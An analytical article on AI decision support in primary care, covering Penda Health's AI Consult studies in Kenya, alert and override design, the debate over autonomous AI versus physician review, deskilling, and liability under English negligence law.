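With each case, the software sends the model written instructions, called a prompt. The prompt summarises local clinical guidelines, describes Penda's clinics and gives sample red, yellow and green responses for each field. Penda can therefore change a rule by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. The prompt can also have gaps. In a survey, one clinician reported problems with advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and asked for Kenyan guidelines for these conditions.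 Another wanted the tool to consider which drugs were available locally.

In one published case, a clinician saw a two-year-old who had vomited four times. A blood test showed anaemia with small red cells, but the clinician entered only bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis. When the clinician left the diagnosis field, a red alert flagged the anaemia and suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician then added iron-deficiency anaemia to the record. Resolving a red alert doesn't mean that the rest of the plan is sound. This one did not flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, although the child had no fever and a strep test was negative.

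Penda had to experiment with when to run the check. It first considered running it only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Checking each field as the clinician leaves it solves this problem and also means clinicians commit to a view before they see the tool's output.

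### The 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its output, so the researchers could see which alerts these clinicians would have received. The total in the study's abstract is 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. Korom and colleagues reported the reductions, and the error rates are calculated from those reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

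| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The tool helped, but the panel judged that about half of the treatment plans still contained an error. These judgments were somewhat unreliable, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether the treatment was wrong.

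In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

The study was not independent of the developers. OpenAI funded it, selected the physician raters and helped analyze the results, and all but one of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which protects against some bias, but they could still have favored the tool if it mainly improved how notes read. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group.

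### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

Installing the tool had little effect at first. In February, during a trial run with training but no further encouragement, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts.

Penda then fixed a delay in the responses and began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

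Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a field's first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. The study can't fully separate these explanations, although the physicians' ratings suggest that at least some of the improvement was real.

By the end of the study, the best-ranked tenth of clinicians had almost no unresolved alerts. If a few alerts are wrong, ranking clinicians this way may lead some to follow bad advice to protect their rank. Managers should also check whether clinicians reject incorrect alerts, because a single resolution rate doesn't measure this.

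The extra work took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

### The 2026 trial and its two opposite figures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients do better when clinicians use AI decision support, in a cluster-randomised trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). They assigned clinicians, along with all their patients, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

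The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
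| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

In the raw figures, failure was slightly less common without the tool. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08).

Raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects when one group has more patients in clinics where failure is common. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but most of the patients treated with it attend Clinic A, where people are sicker.

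| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

Something similar may have happened in the trial. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't give this explanation, and confirming it would require the number of failures in each group at each clinic.

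The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that the raw count of failures was higher with the tool, though that count is not evidence that the tool caused harm.

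The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool indirectly. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in many of the same clinics. Clinicians who used AI Consult in that study and worked without it in the trial may have kept some of the habits they had learned, and colleagues could have passed on advice. Either effect would make the tool look less useful than it was.

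The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why better plans may not change outcomes

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. However, patients' outcomes did not clearly improve.

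Most patients in primary care recover even when the plan is poor. In the first study, about 570 of every 1,000 visits without the tool had a treatment error. In the second, about 20 of every 1,000 patients without the tool had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all 20 failures, there would be one failure for about every 28 errors. The tool prevented about 72 errors per 1,000 visits, which at that rate would prevent two or three failures. The trial was designed to detect a reduction of ten failures. The tool could prevent more than two or three failures if it mainly prevented the most dangerous errors.

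Some errors also cause harm later or to other people. In one published case, a red alert led a clinician to cancel an antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea. The child would probably have recovered within 14 days with or without it, but unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria. The benefits of treating anaemia or high blood pressure also take longer than two weeks to appear.

A better written plan may not mean better care either. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may have partly rated GPT-4o's writing. The trial's measures of specific actions improved less than the ratings did. Clinicians gave antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients when they had the tool and 79% when they did not. They started treatment for 17% of adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure when they had the tool and 24% when they did not. The groups were small,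 and both differences could be due to chance.

Across the whole trial, spending on antibiotics was detectably lower with the tool, by about 15 US cents per patient. The tool cost 4 cents per patient to run, excluding costs such as training and maintenance. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main results.

### A thousand red alerts

The same six physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice, checked whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified.

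| Question | Result for 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The reviewers considered 918 of the alerts definitely or mostly sound. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts, so they followed at least 723 of the sound ones only partly or not at all.

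Clinicians rejected 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came after a clinician had at least partly followed the advice. For example, a clinician might stop an unnecessary antibiotic but not arrange the follow-up that the alert also recommended.

Reviewers considered only 42 of the alerts unsafe or inappropriate, so general caution would have addressed the smaller problem. Clinicians didn't seem to dislike the advice. In the 2025 study, they gave a thumbs-up to 94.5% of the responses they rated, although they rated only one in eight.

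The review can't show why clinicians didn't do more. They may have been too busy or disagreed with the advice. The drug may have been out of stock, or the patient may have refused it, and the notes may not mention either. The reviewers judged the decisions later, from documents alone.

Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being important. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told Michigan Public that she finds its recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. If many alerts were correct but unhelpful, following them all would take time without helping patients much. The review didn't test whether patients did better when clinicians followed the alerts.

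It also doesn't show what the tool missed, because it covered only red alerts. The 2025 study is more informative about this. The next table shows how often physicians found an error in each part of a visit, grouped by the last colour the tool gave that part. It includes visits in which clinicians couldn't see the colours.

| Last colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
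| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours give useful information about treatment, but a third of the plans with a green tick still had an error. They gave no useful information about tests. A clinician who takes a green tick as approval would miss many errors.

### Interrupting clinicians or staying silent

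Penda's experience suggests that advice should appear automatically. An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when clinicians pressed a button, which they did in only about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues cite research on older decision-support software that also found automatic advice improved uptake.

Alerts can help only if clinicians see them. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. The tool was running silently and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died in the AI group, early in the study, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Korom and colleagues judged that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths, but two cases can't show how often pop-up alerts save lives.

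Quieter alerts can matter too. Njeri was treating a four-month-old for a cold when a yellow alert advised her to check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Nobody has compared the same alerts as pop-ups and as silent messages in Penda's clinics. Diagnostic errors fell more in visits with a red alert (31.5%, against 16.0% overall), but clinicians also had more to correct in those visits, so the difference doesn't show whether pop-ups work better.

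### How many alerts are too many

In early tests, alerts could quickly become a nuisance. When a clinician clicked to acknowledge a red alert, the tool checked the unfinished notes again, which could produce another red alert. Penda's engineers fixed this and made the tool more lenient about incomplete patient histories, since acting on every such alert would have required clinicians to document far more than they usually did. Missing vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, still triggered a red alert.

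The colour table shows the trade-off in setting the threshold. If every yellow treatment alert became a pop-up, about 46% of the new interruptions would concern plans in which physicians found no error. If yellow alerts do not pop up, clinicians may overlook the other 54%, which concern plans in which physicians did find an error.

The number of interruptions matters as well as their accuracy. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. If 35–45% of visits produce a red alert, that is about two interruptions an hour, not counting repeat alerts in the same visit. Some are hard to justify. One clinician complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even after they had documented that the patient was vomiting everything, which is a good reason to avoid tablets.

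### Who benefits from alerts and explanations

Evidence from other tools suggests that the same alert won't suit every clinician. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI decision support and found that experienced clinicians seemed to benefit less than inexperienced ones, although the results were mixed. This is another reason not to assume that physicians would gain as much as clinical officers.

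AI Consult gives a reason with each alert. In interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, clinicians thought explanations were more necessary for complex decisions than for simple ones, such as assigning a bed, and some thought junior staff needed them most. But Jackson and colleagues found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Their review also found that clinicians' attitudes to AI predicted whether they accepted its advice. An earlier version, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reported that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell right advice from wrong. Penda's training sessions used real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Such cases are a good way to win clinicians over, but training also needs to show them cases in which an alert was wrong.

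### Requiring reasons for an override

AI Consult requires clinicians to acknowledge a red alert but not to explain why they reject it. Requiring a reason could help managers distinguish a false alarm from a drug shortage or an oversight, but it could also slow clinicians down or lead them to type anything just to close the window.

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, propose a framework to help physicians keep using sound judgment when AI output is unreliable. The amount of checking would depend on how badly a wrong recommendation could hurt the patient, whether the action is urgent or hard to reverse, how uncertain or disputed the advice is, and whether the tool might work worse for some groups of patients. The framework is conceptual, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no prospective evidence supports it. The table compares four of its proposals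 with the nearest evidence from Penda.

| Proposal | Nearest evidence from Penda |
|---|---|
| Interrupt clinicians only for high-risk decisions | Red pop-ups follow this idea, but nobody compared them with another design |
| Require a specific written reason for high-risk decisions | None |
| Monitor how often clinicians override alerts | Penda tracked unresolved red alerts, and errors fell further, but coaching began at the same time |
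| Involve a pharmacist, nurse or specialist in decisions such as chemotherapy doses | None |

A clinic could limit the burden by requiring a reason only when a red alert remains unresolved at the end of the visit. If 20% of visits ended that way, as they later did at Penda, a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour would write about one reason an hour. This requirement is also untested. A hospital could test it by randomly assigning clinicians either to give reasons or only to acknowledge alerts, then comparing how often each group followed sound and unsound advice.

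### Summaries that omit facts

AI-written summaries of a patient's record pose a different problem because they can omit a fact without any sign that it is missing. Pan and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who has been breathless for some time. The summary reads well but omits a recent medication change and makes several unlikely diagnoses sound like a convincing explanation. A physician could check every sentence, find no errors, and still miss the cause.

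Their framework still classes summarizing test results and medication history as a low-risk task, which needs only a check for accuracy, timeliness and omissions. But to find an omission, the physician has to go back to the original record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A summary used to choose a treatment deserves a stricter check than one used to prepare a routine letter.

Software could reduce the problem by copying certain facts straight from the record and displaying them beside the summary. For the breathless 71-year-old woman, these might include her current medicines, any changes in the past three months, her kidney function and her recent ulcer. The physician could then compare the summary with a short, fixed list instead of the whole record. Neither Penda study tested such a display.

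It would also show only what someone had entered, so the woman's ibuprofen would be missing from both the summary and the list. In three of the 12 patient safety reports from the 2025 study, AI Consult could not have helped because the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

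## Who should have the last word and who is liable

Clinicians at Penda could overrule every red alert, and reviewers considered most of their responses unjustified. Professional bodies still want a clinician to have the last word. The most serious objection is that, for some tasks, care is worse when a physician can overrule the AI.

### The case for AI alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay published in JAMA in August 2026. It has four steps:

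1. LLMs already match or outperform licensed physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians may lose skills by using it.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
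4. Physicians who stay involved to correct the AI's errors will therefore probably make its results worse.

According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. For other work, the essay predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. These interests are a good reason to check how the essay uses its evidence, though they don't make its argument wrong.

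### How AI compares with physicians working alone

The table shows some of the results behind the first step, as reported by epocrates and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

| What the study measured | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint, rated favourably (Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations) | 97% | 50% |
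| Appropriate treatment (AMIE, same consultations) | 90% | 37% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (OpenAI's o3, complex cases) | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Median time to the best insulin dose (voice-based AI, type 2 diabetes) | 15 days | more than 56 days |

Only the insulin trial involved treating patients. The 20 physicians compared with o3 saw only some of its cases. In another study, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

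The essay also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, since newer models are better. But the essay itself relies on results from older models, including GPT-4, when they support its case.

### What happens when physicians use the AI

One of those GPT-4 results comes from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues mentioned earlier, which Barney's *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses* describes. The 50 doctors in the trial gained little from GPT-4, scoring 76.3% with it and 73.7% without it, while the model alone scored about 92%.

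Goh's trial is now mainly of historical interest. Its researchers thought physicians needed ready-made prompts or more training in how to question the model. A later trial by Everett and colleagues used the same set of cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. Physicians in that trial scored only two to five points below the AI alone, compared with about 16 points below in Goh's trial. The trials used different physicians, but the comparison suggests that much of the original gap came from how people used the model.

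The essay's broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine and others in tasks such as predicting house prices or writing code. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues also found little sign of teams that beat both.

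### How an override can add errors

Emanuel told Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

The argument depends on how well the physician chooses what to overrule. Suppose a physician reviews 10,000 of an AI's decisions and corrects 80% of its wrong answers, but also replaces 1% of its right answers with wrong ones.

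| AI's accuracy | AI's errors | Errors he corrects | Errors he adds | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 290 |
| 99% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 119 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 102 |

The same physician prevents 710 errors with the weakest AI and adds 92 with the strongest. If c is the share of wrong answers he corrects and w the share of right answers he spoils, his review helps only when the AI's error rate is above

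w / (c + w)

Here the threshold is 0.01 / 0.81, or about 1.2%. It would be lower if overrides caused less harm than the errors they prevent, and higher if they caused more.

Real physicians can perform worse than this imaginary one. The dermatologists in Chanda's study would have been right more often if they had always followed CORA.

Emanuel and his co-authors point to algorithm aversion, people's tendency to distrust advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. It explains why a physician might do worse than the AI. A physician who instead accepts whatever the AI recommends adds few errors but also catches few, so the hospital pays for a review that provides almost no protection.

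### Whether physicians could learn to do better

Most of the 106 experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 studies the experiments came from. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. The median number of tasks was 30. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

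Berger and colleagues compared the combined performance of people and AI with the better of the two alone. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better than either alone.

| Conditions | Difference without feedback (95% credible interval) | Difference with feedback (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
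| AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference is positive, but it is based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so another difference between them may explain the pattern. In the three studies with data detailed enough to show change over time, participants learned to agree with a better AI when they had useful signals about its accuracy. This supports the idea that people can learn, but agreeing with a better AI only lets them catch up with it. To do better than the AI, a physician has to learn which of its answers are wrong.

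It is hard for physicians to learn from overriding AI advice. Berger and colleagues caution that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and a physician may wait months for a patient's outcome or never find out whether the plan he rejected would have worked. A hospital that wants physicians to learn from their overrides has to follow up with the patients and report the results to the physicians.

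Another possibility is to use the physician's judgment without letting him overrule the AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on realistic written cases that found groups of humans and AI were more accurate than either alone, because they made different errors. Berger and colleagues also consider this benefit well documented when software uses a statistical rule to combine independent judgments. For example, if a physician puts the chance of a clot at 30% and an AI puts it at 60%, the rule might take the average. So people can add information even when they are poor at deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. The rule still can't use a fact that neither the physician nor the AI had.

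### Whether better answers mean better care

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji, a physician, accepts that AI may do well at separate tasks but doubts that this is the right test. He compares the argument with decades of efforts to improve hospital quality. Hospitals often measured processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, and found that better scores didn't always mean healthier patients. He cites the Penda trial, where written plans improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

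Ranji's objection applies to physicians too, because nobody has shown that letting them overrule the AI improves patients' outcomes. The objection is a good reason to run trials that compare AI alone, physicians alone and both together. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics and says a lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment is holding it back.

The AMA objects more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA's new framework makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's preferences. This describes the work well, but it doesn't show that physicians do it better than an AI would. Whyte's other objections are easier to test. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*,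 he points out that many of the studies were simulations and that some don't support the essay's thesis.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts the essay's main premise when someone has already selected the facts, but he has doubts about what happens before then. He cites an Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a clinical summary.

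Emanuel and Baker-Butler object, in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the laypeople were passing on someone else's case. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", which a patient in pain would be less likely to do. This is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't show that patients would report everything that matters. The 71-year-old woman would know how breathless she was, but not that her ibuprofen was relevant.

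They also cite the virtual-clinic study by Zeltzer and colleagues, in which an AI questioned patients itself, and stress that the physicians did worse than the AI despite having access to its advice. But nobody knows how many of the physicians looked at that advice, so the study can't show that they made it worse. An autonomous clinic would also have to care for the patients for whom the AI gave no recommendation.

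Wachter also argues that a job can include work nobody notices until it is gone. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to residents. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a worse diagnostician might lead to deaths. They are right that kindness can't compensate for a missed clot. But a hospital could let an AI choose the tests and have a physician explain the result, so patients need not choose between kindness and better diagnosis.

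### How far the argument reaches in complex care

The third step applies only where AI is consistently better than physicians, and nobody has shown this for patients like the woman with a clot, a recent ulcer and weak kidneys. The essay's treatment evidence concerns care that follows guidelines, but the guidelines for her conditions conflict. Even MCE, the lung cancer system built for complex cases, often left gaps when the facts changed. According to Medical Economics, a few studies since 2024 have also found that physicians alone match or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

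Frequent AI errors give a physician more to correct, but he may not be able to find them. On the written cases about what to do next, physicians without AI scored far below o1-preview. A physician who scores that low may change many of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. If he corrected 40% of the AI's errors but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, his review would help only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time.

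For now, physicians should keep the last word on treatment in complex cases, because they can examine the patient, discover missing facts and ask which risk the patient would rather take. These abilities justify overruling the AI for a specific reason, such as a new finding or the patient's choice, but only weakly justify overruling it out of general doubt. If physicians' overrides do more harm than good in trials with complex patients, hospitals should restrict them.

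Forecasts to 2030 are harder to judge. Newer models may become consistently better at complex care, as predicted in the essay. In a reply to the essay, the physician Prasad also thinks AI alone may come to outperform doctors who use it.

### Letting AI act within limits

A clinician can control what an AI does without reviewing every decision, by setting limits in advance and letting the AI act within them.

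Adjusting insulin suits this arrangement because the goal is a number and the next readings show whether a change worked. The physician could set the target, the largest change allowed in one step and the highest total dose. The AI would have to stop and call him if the patient's blood sugar fell too low, a reading was missing or the patient reported an illness, so he would spend his time on the exceptions. Limits can also fail. If the sensor misses an episode of low blood sugar, a rule based on its readings won't stop the AI from raising the dose.

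Renewing a prescription is also a fairly narrow task, because a clinician has already chosen the drug. It can still become risky, for example if the patient's kidneys have worsened since the first prescription. Doctronic offers a chatbot for renewals, according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. The company also offers an "AI doctor" with the much wider task of discussing symptoms, suggesting diagnoses and sometimes referring people to a human physician.

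Wachter's book *A Giant Leap* sorts possible uses of AI by feasibility and risk, as Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* explains. He puts diagnosis among those with high risk and low feasibility. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author call for going beyond narrow tasks and experimenting with care in which AI is in control.

Someone would have to decide which systems may act alone. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether it is time to license clinical AI. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks, but LLMs that support both diagnosis and treatment fit poorly into that clearance process. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before the US Congress, would let AI prescribe medicines without a human's approval. Axios reports that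 the FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026 that considers assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians.

A licence could specify the tasks an AI may perform and the patients it may treat, require a period of supervised practice, and expire unless the AI continues to perform well. But a licensing exam can miss important errors, since models that do well on medical benchmarks are not always safe in real consultations. An update can also suddenly change how an AI behaves, so a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new exam. And a licence wouldn't settle who pays when the AI harms someone.

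### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Medical Economics notes that researchers have documented it among endoscopists after exposure to AI-assisted colonoscopy. This is a warning for other specialties, but the size of any loss may differ because spotting growths during a colonoscopy is different work from choosing a treatment.

Oversight is at risk because a physician may become worse at catching errors while the AI makes him look better. Suppose the physician who corrected 80% of an AI's errors and spoiled 1% of its right answers loses practice, and now corrects 40% and spoils 2%. His review used to help with any AI that was wrong more than 1.2% of the time, but now it helps only above 4.8%. With an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, his review used to reduce the total number of errors and now increases it.

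This decline would not show up in scores measured with the AI switched on. To find it, a hospital has to test physicians on cases without AI and repeat the test over the years. It can also ask them to answer some cases before they see the AI's output, which both measures their unaided skill and gives them practice.

The essay uses deskilling to argue for letting AI work alone, but deskilling is also a reason to keep physicians in practice, because hospitals need them when the AI fails. Emanuel himself told Southwick that power cuts and cyberattacks will require doctors who can work without AI. A hospital that gives a task entirely to AI must therefore either train some people to do it without AI or accept that the task will stop when the system does.

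### Blame in both directions

If a patient is harmed, a lawyer can ask the physician why he followed wrong advice from an AI or why he ignored correct advice. Official comments can add to the pressure. Demasi reports in *RFK Jr says AI can give you a second medical opinion* that Calley Means, a senior adviser at the US health department, wrote on X that it would be "medical negligence" for a doctor to give advice without insisting that the patient also consult AI. The post doesn't change the legal standard, but a worried physician may still react to it.

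Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, questions whether this is fair. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls her example of an AI that is right 20 times in a row and then goes badly wrong. By then the physician has learned to trust it, but the patient will sue him. Twenty right answers in a row are weak evidence that an AI is reliable, because one that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of giving them.

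Liability can also push a physician away from the decision he thinks best. Suppose he thinks his own answer has a 70% chance of being right and the AI's has a 30% chance. If he expects a court to excuse him for following the AI but demand an explanation for rejecting it, following it is safer for him but worse for the patient. If he expects blame only for trusting the AI, he has a reason to ignore it even when it is probably right. Courts would do the least damage if they judged either choice by the reasons he had at the time.

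Holding physicians responsible doesn't give them the means to check AI recommendations. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Price that many clinicians know little about AI or systematic bias, tend to trust AI recommendations (automation bias) and work under too much time pressure for careful oversight. Price expects better teaching to improve clinicians' knowledge, but not to remove automation bias. The time pressure is worst in poorly funded clinics, so a rule that relies on careful checking will protect their patients least.

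### When the law might expect a physician to use AI

Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, examines these questions under English negligence law. Her paper covers analytical tools that find patterns in medical data, not generative systems such as LLMs. It proposes how courts should reason, and not all of it is settled law.

English courts ask whether a physician's choice was unreasonable, not whether it was wrong. Under *Bolam* (1957), a physician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must be logically defensible. Physicians who ignore a useful tool would therefore not be protected indefinitely just because ignoring it is common.

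Berz argues that an AI's better average accuracy is not enough to create a duty to use it. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor with this patient. She also worries that a rule based on averages would sacrifice groups that the training data cover poorly. In her framework, a duty to use a tool arises only when three conditions hold:

- A regulator has approved it for this use.
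- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for England, has endorsed it.
- Physicians can find out in advance what the tool is for, what data it learned from and where it performs poorly.

A physician who then doesn't use the tool has to explain why. Good reasons include the tool being unavailable, the patient falling outside the group it was designed for, and the patient refusing after being properly informed. Unease or a few bad experiences would not be enough.

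A physician has a duty to follow the tool's advice only if using the tool for this patient is lawful and appropriate, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and the physician can understand, in clinical terms, why it made this recommendation. Even then, rejecting the advice isn't automatically negligent, but the physician needs a reason based on the patient or on a known limit of the tool.

The demand for an understandable reason is the most questionable condition. Berz suggests methods such as heatmaps, but in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not detectably help clinicians resist a biased model. A tool could therefore meet the condition with explanations that don't help anyone catch its errors. The condition also means that physicians would never have a duty to follow a very accurate tool that gives no explanation, and Emanuel and colleagues could object that patients would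 get worse care as a result. Results from similar past patients may give a physician a better reason to trust a tool than a heatmap does.

### When following AI could be negligent

Berz's own example is a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour. The physician orders no further tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour, the damage is irreversible. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally count as reasonable. That protection weakens in several situations:

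- The physician used the tool outside its stated purpose or on a more complex case than it was built for.
- Nobody had validated it for patients like this one.
- The heatmap or other explanation contradicted the tool's conclusion, and he did no further test.
- The possible harm was grave, the tool gave no understandable reason, and he did not look for other evidence.

A physician can more easily defend relying on an AI's answer when an examination, a scan or a laboratory test confirms it, even if nobody can explain how the AI reached it.

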